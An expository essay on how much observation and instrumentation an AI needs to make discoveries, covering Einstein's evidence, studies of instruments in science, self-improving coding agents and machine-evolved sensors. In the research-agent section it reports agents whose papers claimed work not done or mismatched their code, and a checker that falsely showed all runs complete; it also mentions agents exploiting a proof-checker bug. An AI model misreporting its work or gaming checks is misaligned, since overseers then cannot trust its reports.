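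One uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels, holds more than seven million bits. That is far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations, but almost none of those bits bear on whether Einstein or Newton is right. Near the Earth's surface, their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, and a webcam can locate an apple to perhaps one part in a thousand. Closing that gap by averaging would take about a trillion independent frames, or more than a thousand years of video at 30 frames per second. Even then, draughts and flaws in the lens would spoil the result.

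titotal argues that the webcam could not even establish Newton's theory. Apples that all fall at the same rate might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything equally. To explain the fall by masses attracting each other, the AI would have to imagine an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. The apple and grass pictures in titotal's post are themselves computer-generated, and according to titotal the code behind them contains neither theory of gravity.

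These arguments are against a strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim, in which the system gives relativity a decent probability. On a weaker reading, the system only includes relativity among the possibilities. This is more plausible, because mathematicians had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. But then the system has learned very little from the webcam, and it would be unwise to build anything that works only if relativity is true.

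The plot also depends on new observations at important moments. A whole planet thinks for ten years without choosing between the two theories, and then 128 new bits of data bring it much closer to a decision. The humans get their nanomachines only after reading the aliens' physics papers, learning from the aliens' experiments and sending instructions to the aliens' laboratories.

Yudkowsky and Kelly disagree about how much observation a very intelligent system would need. Yudkowsky doesn't defend thinkism in its most extreme form. In the MIRI reply, he wrote that he knew of no major technical voice in the field, himself included, who claimed that problem-solving could go on independently of the environment.

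### What Einstein already had

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to Einstein in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. But they argue that thinking can often replace a test, because earlier observations contain the answer.

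Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is general relativity, which they say waited eight years for a test on new data. Photographs of the 1919 eclipse then showed that the Sun's gravity had bent starlight as Einstein predicted. They argue that careful thinkers had no need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Scientists gave Einstein less credit for explaining this because the data were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think people need to discount older data only because they are prone to hindsight bias and cheating.

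Old data can test a new theory, and Einstein used Mercury's orbit in this way. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of his theory accounted for less than half the observed discrepancy between the orbit and Newton's predictions. The final version, of November 1915, gave the right figure.

The eight years in Yudkowsky and Soares's account must run from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction of how far the Sun would bend starlight. That prediction was about half the final value of 1.75 arcseconds. He corrected it by further thought years before the eclipse, which supports their argument. But anyone who trusted his reasoning in 1911 would have been wrong by about a factor of two.

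Einstein also had much better data than a webcam could provide. As titotal points out, astronomers found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit through centuries of precise telescope observations. Loránd Eötvös had used a delicate balance to show that gravity accelerates different materials equally, to better than one part in ten million. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for changes in the speed of light as the Earth moves, and found none. Einstein needed few observations, but they were unusually precise, and other people had built the instruments. His example is encouraging for an AI that has a good archive, but much less so for one that needs a fact nobody has measured.

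Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a cleverer civilisation could have found quicker tests. If it already had spaceflight, for instance, it could have used clocks on satellites to check the theory in less than a day. This is a fair point about the value of good equipment, but the civilisation would first have had to spend time building the rockets.

They also suggest making devices that work whichever theory is true. They say the engineers of the GPS satellites did this by programming two clocks, one with Einstein's correction and one without. Preparing for both answers is easy when there is one open question, but 20 independent questions have more than a million combinations of answers, and the method works only if one design can cope with most of them.

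### Instruments in the history of discovery

Einstein is one case, and a sceptic could reply with Galileo's telescope. Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, examined 761 major discoveries in *Redefining the scientific method* (2024). These were all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven textbooks about great scientists. He checked the main publication for each discovery and found that 94 per cent had used observation, 75 per cent had used an experiment, and all of them had needed a sophisticated method or instrument.

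The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Krauss counts mathematical and statistical methods as tools. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes counts as using a tool, although Penrose observed nothing, and it is hard to think of a modern discovery that wouldn't count. The 94 per cent is more informative, because it means that only about one discovery in 17 came from theory without new observation. Some of the discoverers who ran no experiment also relied on other people's instruments. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images to work out the structure of DNA.

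These figures do not show how soon discoveries followed new tools, but another of Krauss's studies, summarised by the careers website AcademicJobs, looked at this. In 25 per cent of Nobel discoveries the discoverers had invented the tool themselves, in 47 per cent they had adopted somebody else's, and in 28 per cent the discovery was the tool. The gap between tool and discovery averaged 30 years in the 1800s, while 51 per cent of discoveries after 1975 came within four years of the tool. This account is second-hand, although the 28 per cent matches Krauss's count of 149 methods and tools among the 533 Nobel discoveries.

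Krauss concludes that new tools drive discovery. In *Predictable serendipity*, he reports that about one in six major discoveries were lucky finds. He argues that even these tend to follow soon after a new tool, and that other researchers could have made them with the same equipment. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields to a new method or tool. But in about a quarter of those, such as laser physics, the field is the tool, so the connection is partly true by definition.

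The main weakness of this work is that Krauss starts from successes. To know how much a new instrument raises the chance of a discovery, he would also need to count the instruments that led to no discovery and the discoveries possible without a new instrument. In its summary, AcademicJobs praises the predictive power of his statistical models but says they explain at most a quarter of the variation. Nobel committees may also favor work that involves instruments. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, finds that over the last 40 years the chemistry prize has gone most often to people who developed new research methods.

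Evidence from ordinary papers doesn't depend on what Nobel committees prefer. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) analysed more than three million articles from 1980 to 2019 and found that the share mainly offering a new method had doubled. This doesn't show whether the new methods caused more discoveries.

Krauss found that most of the ten tools that contributed most often to Nobel discoveries cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, which is encouraging for an AI that has to build its own tools. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator for about $25, or $467 today. The inventors usually started from a fault in an existing tool. Arne Tiselius, for instance, developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules by their electric charge, because the ultracentrifuge did not separate proteins well enough. But the cost figures seem to cover little more than materials.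 They leave out the laboratories and training the inventors already had, and other people's cheap prototypes that never worked.

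## Making new inputs and tools in software

Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis because the existing instrument worked badly. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can similarly write programs to replace ones that work badly. A prototype may take seconds of computing instead of months in a workshop, so software is the easiest place for an AI to start making its own inputs and tools.

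### How an agent makes a tool

Suppose an agent has to combine humidity records from thirty greenhouses, where some records list the day first in dates and others the month first.

1. The agent notices that it keeps getting dates wrong.
2. It writes a program that looks in each file for a date with only one possible reading, such as 25/03, and converts the rest to match.
3. It tests the program on files whose dates it already knows, and corrects any errors.
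4. It saves the program with a short description of what it does.
5. When a later task involves similar files, it finds the description and runs the program.

Testing needs the most care. *CrossEnv* (2026), which describes a way to build practice environments for agents, gives a typical procedure. A program that reads data must return the right information and leave the data unchanged. If a program is meant to change data, a second query must confirm the change. The procedure also tests invalid inputs and sends every failure back to the coding agent for another attempt. Agents need these retries, since even the best models in *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) struggled to write a working tool in one attempt from a general description of the need.

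A large collection of tools also makes it harder for the agent to find the right one. *ToolLibGen* (2025) treats this as a serious bottleneck, and *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes a system that regularly merges similar tools and deletes others.

Two projects from 2023 started much of this work. Voyager, which *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) counts among the pioneers, plays the video game Minecraft and saves a program for each skill it learns. Its developers found that progress levelled off without the saved programs, and that they still helped in a new Minecraft world. In the other project, "Large Language Models as Tool Makers", a capable model writes a function from a few worked examples, and a cheaper model applies it to new cases. According to *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), one function can serve hundreds of cases, which spreads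 the cost of the capable model.

### Whether it helps to keep the tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-making by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 654 simulated office tasks. Some agents had only a fixed set of ready-made functions. Others had a shell, a text interface where they could write and run their own programs. A third group of agents had the shell and a folder for saving their tools, and were told to reuse them.

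Agents with a shell scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher than agents with the menu on tasks in a simulated software company, and 5 to 7 points higher on banking, consulting and legal tasks. Adding the folder produced no detectable further gain. Across all tests, the models saved 75 tools and used 42 of them in a later task. GPT-5.5's saved tools failed 16 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 14 per cent for code it wrote fresh.

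The agents without a folder also made tools, but they threw them away. Writing programs helped a great deal but keeping them did not, probably because a strong model can rewrite a short program almost as easily as it can look one up. A library should matter more if the tools are hard to get right or the same operation comes up often. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that on scientific problems, most tools made by earlier methods were used only once or twice. Its own method favoured basic operations such as unit conversions, and many of its tools were used 10 to 50 times or more. Frequent use shows that a tool is general, but not that it improved the answers.

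### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent is a language model and the ordinary code around it, called a scaffold. The scaffold determines which commands the model can use, how it sees files and when it tries again. Because the scaffold is code, an agent that can program can try to improve it.

Over 15 rounds of self-improvement, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) raised its score from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several tools that the agent made for itself, including a better editor and a program for finding where a piece of code defines a given name.

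The best-documented system of this kind is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for a language-model agent, so the system used tests instead. It started with one simple agent that could run shell commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent studied the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

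The best agents kept much of their advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model inside them or tested them instead on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Test and conditions | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
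| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

In one comparison version, the original agent always made the changes, and progress soon tapered off. Another version kept only the latest agent, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. The full system beat both, but these versions could also make tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from tools. The winning agent had a more precise file editor, but it also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best one.

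The transfer results make it unlikely that the agents merely learned the quirks of one test. But all the tests used automatic grading, which has the weaknesses Reed described. The language model itself never changed, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

Later systems have higher reported scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its descendants' performance, reached 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites another system at 78.3 per cent on a selection of 60 tasks. These systems used different models and sets of tasks, so the rising scores may come as much from better models as from better self-revision. Live-SWE-agent instead changes its tools while working on a problem, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

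### Improving the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine suggested changes using a fixed procedure that humans had written for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure part of the code the agent could edit, and tried the result on other kinds of task.

One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Median accuracy rose from zero to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a system that people had designed. The zero is misleading because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format. In another task, the agent wrote rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on rewards for walking, then had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Its score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.213 when the procedure for making changes stayed fixed. Many of its rewards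 taught the robot to jump, while those from a version of the older system that people had adapted to the task often only made it stand tall.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the improved procedure to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced an agent that scored 0.62, while the original procedure typically made no progress. This is good evidence that something general had carried over. But when they let the system keep improving itself for 200 rounds, it reached 0.64 with the transferred agent and 0.61 from scratch, a difference that could easily be chance. The transfer gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the final level.

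The agent had built itself a memory, which was part of what carried over. In one entry, it recorded that its latest version was accepting 94 per cent of papers after an earlier correction had gone too far, and it then wrote stricter criteria for rejection. It had also written a program to track its progress, which subtracted the average of five earlier scores from the average of the latest five, so a positive result meant that it was improving.

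### What software can and cannot observe

Software can give an agent a new input by calculating it from data the agent already has, as the progress tracker did with the agent's stored scores. It can also connect the agent to an existing data source, such as a weather station's online feed. Detecting a property that no available instrument responds to requires a new device.

Software cannot replace a physical sensor, because it relies on readings from existing hardware and, by the data-processing inequality, processing those readings cannot add information about what was measured. Software can still collect new readings, for instance by pointing a telescope at a neglected patch of sky, but the telescope will record only the kinds of light it can detect. An AI without a gas detector could learn about the gas around a tomato plant only if the gas affected something its other sensors register,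 such as the colour of the leaves on camera.

Calculating a new quantity can be very valuable. Around 2009 Kristine Larson, a geophysicist at the University of Colorado, showed that ordinary GPS receivers can measure the depth of snow. A receiver's antenna picks up each satellite's signal directly and also after it has bounced off the ground. As the satellite climbs, the two copies alternately strengthen and weaken each other. The number of these cycles is

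N = 2h × (sin e₂ − sin e₁) ÷ λ

where h is the antenna's height above the reflecting surface, λ is the wavelength, and e₁ and e₂ are the satellite's angles above the horizon at the start and end. With an antenna two metres up and a wavelength of 24.4 centimetres, a satellite climbing from 5 to 30 degrees produces about 6.8 cycles over bare ground. Half a metre of snow raises the reflecting surface and cuts this to about 5.1.

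Geologists had already installed many such receivers in the western United States to track ground movement, and the method let researchers also use them as snow gauges. Engineers had mostly treated the reflections as a source of error. The calculation is short, but somebody had to realise that the reflections were worth measuring and then check the results against real snow.

### Research without a ready-made score

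People chose the tests for the self-improving agents above, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth measuring. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without such a test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and rented processors for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper.

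The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. People stepped in only to patch a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after tests on small amounts of artificial or hand-picked data. The agent looking for unfamiliar data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed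 out many of the same weaknesses, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw most of the same failures. But the study still covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed.

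A larger test of newer models gave a similar result. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 follow-up projects that needed only a computer, mostly from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because the paper did not match its code or reported work the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. The standard was strict, since a single missed item counted as failure. When Lee and colleagues required only 90 per cent of the items on scientific success, Astra passed on four projects. Astra was also the automated judge, so it graded its own papers.

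In one case, the agent Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off the list it used to launch its runs. It then wrote a program to check for missing results, and the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. The program worked as written, but it used the same list, so it could not detect the missing experiments.

These results suggest that the hardest parts of the loop, at least in software, are choosing a worthwhile question and judging what the results mean. Building the tool is now comparatively easy. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) offers weak support. Two AI reviewers rated five agent-written papers much higher for correctness than for novelty, but no person graded them.

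Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, thinks the main gap is verification, an AI's ability to tell whether what it has made is any good. He told Martin Schlak in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (*Der Spiegel*, 2026) that people also still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. The missing experiments support his view about verification, but better criticism might not be enough, because the agents in the NeurIPS projects received sound objections and did not change course.

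Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, is more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining, and he put the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Clune co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such an AI, so he has a financial interest in its success.

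## Machines that build or design physical sensors

Since the 1950s, researchers have been trying to get machines to produce new physical sensors. The machines that came closest to making their own sensors made very crude ones. Software has designed much better instruments, but people have to build them, and some exist only as designs.

### Cariani's theory

Peter Cariani, who studied hearing at the Massachusetts Eye and Ear Infirmary, worked out what it would mean for a machine to choose its own senses. Cariani (1998) describes animals and robots as having sensors, effectors and a coordinating part that turns readings into actions. He distinguishes four types of device according to what experience can change in them:

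1. fixed devices, in which nothing changes
2. devices that change only their coordination, so that the same readings lead to different actions
3. devices that change their sensors or effectors
4. devices that can change all of their hardware

Bird, Layzell and colleagues point out in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) that most production-line robots are fixed. In a later summary, *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, Cariani says that virtually all trainable machines change only their coordination, meaning how they respond to what they sense. Training a language model likewise changes how it responds to text but not what reaches it.

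A machine can only make distinctions that its sensors support. Suppose a program has to sort infected tomato plants from healthy ones by height and leaf colour. If the two kinds of plant are completely mixed on a graph of height against colour, no amount of training will separate them. Adding a gas detector gives the graph a third axis, and the plants may then fall into two clear groups. Retuning the existing colour sensor, perhaps to infrared, would move the points on the original two axes, which might also separate the groups.

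Normally a human designer notices when a device's readings are inadequate and supplies better ones. Cariani says that a device has a degree of "epistemic autonomy" when it can choose the kinds of information it receives rather than depending entirely on its designer. This would be most useful when the designer doesn't know what the device will need to measure.

Bird and colleagues compare a machine's basic readings and actions to the letters of an alphabet. Learning can combine existing letters into new words, but a new sensor adds a letter. Their example of ordinary learning is a small research robot, the Khepera, that learned to tell from size alone which objects it could lift. It formed this new category only from readings its makers had already provided.

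Cariani describes four ways to change what a device can sense. The easiest is prosthesis, which means putting another object between an existing sensor and the world. For example, a Geiger counter turns radiation, which people cannot feel, into clicks they can hear, so they can detect it without any change to their ears.

Active measurement gets new information from the same sensors by moving something. A child who pokes an object finds out whether it is loose, which looking might not reveal. An AI that blows gas away from half of its tomato plants is doing the same thing. While a hand is poking something, it cannot do anything else. But if the device can use tools, active measurement can in principle include everything that experimental science does.

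A system can also build a new sensor. The immune system, for example, constantly produces antibodies, which are molecules that bind to foreign substances. It makes more of the ones that bind well, varies them slightly, and selects again. A new sensor lets a system distinguish more things, unlike a Geiger counter, whose clicks take up some of the listener's existing hearing. The system must also develop a way to use the extra readings.

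Cariani's remaining strategy, internalized sensing, copies outside events into the device in detail and then forms detectors for whatever turns out to matter. In the inner ear, for example, sound moves a fluid, and hair cells respond to the motion. Cariani suggests that groups of nerve cells could form in a similar way to detect new patterns in signals the brain already receives. This is closer to the software methods in the previous section than to building an instrument.

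He also proposed combining sensor-building with ordinary machine learning. A program would train on its existing readings, and if it could not perform well enough, a second system would search for a new sensor and the training would start again. In 1998 he knew of only one kind of device, then 40 years old, that might do the searching.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), built a device from a dish of ferrous sulphate solution containing several small platinum electrodes. Bird and Di Paolo describe how it worked in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (2008). Iron came out of the solution and formed thin threads where the current was strongest. A thread conducted electricity better than the solution, so it drew more current and grew, while a thread with no current tended to dissolve.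 The power supply could deliver only a limited current, so the threads competed for it.

The dish had a simple kind of memory. When Pask changed the distribution of current, a different network of threads slowly grew. When he changed it back, the old network tended to return, and it returned faster if it had been stable for a long time.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Stafford Beer, a fellow cybernetician who worked for a steel company, cut sections out of the threads and watched the gaps close. They then chose sound as a harder test, because the dish had no prepared response to it. They connected one or more of the electrodes to equipment that showed the dish's electrical response, and rewarded a response to sound by supplying more current. The extra current let the threads grow more but did not specify where or in what shape. Near dawn they hung a microphone out of an upstairs window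 to pick up the traffic in Baker Street, and Beer recalled Pask looking at the dish and saying that it was growing an ear.

Pask reported more controlled results in 1959. One network came to respond to a tone of 50 hertz (cycles per second) and, with further training, could distinguish it from a tone of 100 hertz. Bird and colleagues say the training took about half a day. Pask also reported networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

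People chose the task, made the dish and decided when to increase the current, but nobody designed the arrangement of threads, so Cariani counts it as a new sensor. Any liquid responds a little to vibration, temperature and chemical changes, so the dish could in principle become sensitive to many things its makers had not planned for. In *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask (1960) argued that anyone who wants to use such a network's ability to organise itself must study it as a natural historian would. In practice this meant watching the threads and encouraging useful tendencies, much as an animal trainer does.

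The evidence that the dish learned to hear is poor. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded it. Pask continued the work at the University of Illinois, but Bird and Di Paolo lacked clear details of the experiments and knew of no independent replication. If the microphone fed an electrical signal into the dish, the microphone detected the sound and the threads only had to respond to electricity. In Cariani's account, the liquid itself picked up outside vibrations, which would be more impressive. Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 hertz, so anyone repeating the tone experiment would also have to rule out interference from nearby equipment.

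Later work supports parts of the story. Bird and colleagues published photographs of a metal thread growing in copper sulphate, but the photographs don't show that the thread could detect sound. *Adaptive growth processes* presents a very simple computer model intended to explain how a structure that distinguishes two sounds could emerge from a uniform solution. The model could show that this process is possible, but not that it happened in Pask's dish.

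### The evolved radio

The other classic case is much better documented. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without one.

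He built a board with ten transistors and about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect them in almost any arrangement. A computer then ran a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. It generated a set of random switch settings.
2. It set the switches, which produced a real circuit in under a millisecond.
3. It measured the circuit's output and gave it a score.
4. It combined and slightly altered the settings that had scored well, and tested the results in the same way.

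The target was 25,000 hertz. For any circuit whose output was above 60 hertz, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples taken over about two milliseconds. A steady signal at the target got the whole frequency reward, and a steady signal at 20,000 hertz got four-fifths of it. If the frequency varied by a factor of two, the circuit could get at most half.

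Layzell scored circuits with output at or below 60 hertz only on signal strength, so that picking up mains hum would not raise their frequency score. He rewarded strength even when the output was just noise, because earlier trials that rewarded only real oscillation had failed. Random arrangements of transistors rarely oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals, showed that their output was weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Those signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to get a good score.

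A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, connected through a switch that was off and had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate also responded when someone's hand came near, as one would expect with such an input. Nobody had planned any of this, but the published version of Bird and colleagues' article mistakenly credited the researchers with setting up the aerial. A correction later credited the circuits.

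People supplied the goal, the transistors, the board and, by accident, the radio signals, while the search determined the connections. Bird and Layzell call the result only the second device, after Pask's, whose sensors arose in a way comparable to biological evolution.

That is a fair description of how the circuit arose, but it was a sensor only in a limited sense, because nothing in the experiment used the radio signal to learn about the computers that produced it. The circuit got a high score without doing its task, like the AI agents that used a bug in a proof checker. It would presumably have lost that score away from those computers, because it had no oscillation of its own. To use the discovery, a system would have had to notice that the output came from outside the circuit, identify its source and then choose to measure it, all of which people did afterwards.

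### Dependence on local conditions

Even the successful oscillators were fragile. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, although the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. The researchers could restart one of these circuits with the iron off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30 per cent. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because current was passing through the instrument.

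Adrian Thompson had seen similar behaviour at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. He used a genetic algorithm to configure a small corner of a reprogrammable chip to distinguish a 1,000-hertz signal from a 10,000-hertz one. An engineer would normally include a clock or timing components, but Thompson's circuit had neither. Bird and Layzell say its timing depended on a subtle electrical property of the chip, possibly the tiny amounts of charge that its parts store even though they weren't designed to.

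Some parts of the chip had no apparent connection to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It worked reliably across the temperature range used in the search, about 10°C wide, but less well outside it. It also performed worse when he moved the design to another area of the chip, though a short further search restored its performance. The circuit did not sense anything new, because Thompson fed both signals into it directly. But it shows that trial and error on real hardware can make use of physical effects that nobody specified, and that the result may fail when those effects change.

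Bird and Layzell argue that this is also why a simulation cannot evolve a truly new sensor. The programmer has to specify how each part of the simulated world affects each simulated component, which fixes the possible kinds of sensing from the start. Their own results give this some support. When they simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the circuits failed to oscillate. The circuit that needed an oscilloscope worked in simulation only after the researchers had learned that the instrument mattered and included it.

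In principle, a detailed enough simulation of the board, the room and the computers would have included the radio waves too, but it would take an enormous amount of calculation. Bird and colleagues acknowledge that whether computation alone can produce new basic elements is controversial. Restricting the search to well-understood components prevents a circuit from using an effect nobody has thought of, but it also makes the circuit more reliable and easier to copy. That trade-off will often be worthwhile for an instrument whose readings other people have to trust.

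### Robots that alter their sensors

Braccini, who reviews later work on robot sensors in his papers on a "metasensor", finds that evolutionary searches usually choose the number, type and position of sensors from a list that people have drawn up. Such searches can still be useful. One produced robots with fewer sensors than it had available, even though the score didn't penalize using more.

A metasensor is a layer between the world and a robot's existing sensors. It has sensors of its own, interprets their readings and sends the robot signals of a kind it already accepts. Braccini (2024) proposed the idea in *Metasensor* without an experiment. A simple version would attach a thermometer and a lamp to a small robot that responds only to light. The lamp would get brighter as the temperature rose, so the robot would respond to heat without changing its own hardware or software, which is prosthesis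 in Cariani's sense.

In an expanded version of *Metasensor*, Braccini (2025) tested the idea in a simulation. The robot steered away from light, and the metasensor had to make it avoid red areas on the floor instead. Four ground sensors detected red, and a small neural network converted their readings into false light signals for the robot. A genetic algorithm adjusted the network over 100 generations, rewarding fast, straight movement that avoided the red areas.

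The red areas covered about a third of the floor. In tests of the best networks from 30 separate searches, the robot spent a median of 53.5 steps out of 1,000 on red. With rules that Braccini wrote by hand, using his knowledge of how the robot reacted to light, the average was about 78 steps over ten simulations. The search did not need that knowledge, which would be an advantage with a robot whose software nobody can inspect.

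Braccini calls this the first true case of sensor evolution in a robotic system, which seems too generous. He decided that the robot needed to detect red and gave it four sensors for doing so, and the search only determined how the robot used them. By Cariani's classification, the search changed the coordination. More ambitiously, Braccini suggests that future versions start with a broadband sensor, such as one that registers electric fields from 10 million to 26.5 billion hertz, and let the system discover which signals matter. People would still make the sensor, but they would not have to know what it was going to measure.

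In 2013, Surya Nurzaman and colleagues reported on a robot arm that made part of its own sensor. Its only built-in sensor was a camera, but it could melt glue, form it into probes of different shapes and sizes, and attach them to its tip. The arm then touched an object with a probe and used the camera to observe what happened. This let it distinguish objects that looked identical but differed in softness or temperature.

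The glue probe let the robot measure something new, since the camera could not have made either distinction by itself. The probe combined prosthesis with active measurement. But people had chosen what the robot would measure and equipped it to do so. Braccini also considers the process expensive and too specific to one material and purpose to apply widely.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project automated more of the building. It combined simulated robots with ones that machines fabricated autonomously, according to Mike Angus, a project engineer quoted by the technology news site OODA Loop. The robots had 3D-printed bodies, but their sensors and motors were ready-made modules that the project called "organs". A search for new designs can put organs in unexpected places, but it can only use organs that someone has already manufactured.

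### Designs for gravitational-wave detectors

Software can do much more if it only has to produce a design. In 2025 the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a search for better gravitational-wave detectors. Existing detectors such as LIGO split a laser beam, send the two halves along arms that are kilometres long, and recombine them. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, which alters the combined light.

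A designer of such an instrument has to choose the components, their positions and their settings. Trying every arrangement would take far too long, so Krenn, Drori and Adhikari began with a large grid that had room for many lasers, mirrors and other optical parts, each with adjustable settings. A mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror, so the program could add or remove one by gradually changing its reflectivity. This let the program search for a layout by adjusting numbers instead of choosing among separate layouts.

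The program used a physics simulator to calculate how much noise would obscure a gravitational wave at each frequency. It then changed the settings in whichever direction reduced the noise. This method can stop at a design that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The program therefore ran many searches from different starting points and concentrated on the promising ones. It also tried removing parts to find out which were unnecessary.

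The researchers chose what counted as a good detector. One goal was low noise at the frequencies an exploding star might produce, and another was low noise at those that follow a collision of two neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars. They also set practical limits, such as on the laser power that mirrors have to withstand. They compared the designs with Voyager, a proposed LIGO upgrade, and optimised its settings too, which makes the comparison fairer.

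The researchers report that their best designs could increase the volume of space in which a detector can observe events by up to 50 times. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so such a detector could observe an event about 3.7 times as far away. The gain is smaller for some designs and some kinds of event. The researchers released 50 of the designs in a public collection they call a "zoo".

These gains are predictions from a simulator, and none of the designs exists as a full-size detector. A real instrument would have to keep all its mirrors aligned and work despite any effects the simulator leaves out. It would also take a long time to build. LIGO made its first detection 25 years after it was approved.

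Understanding a design can also take time. Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* in 2025 that the program's early designs were too complicated for people to understand. One design added a three-kilometre ring where light circulated before reaching the detector's output. The team took months to work out that the ring probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. In that case, the program's contribution was to show that an existing idea was worth using.

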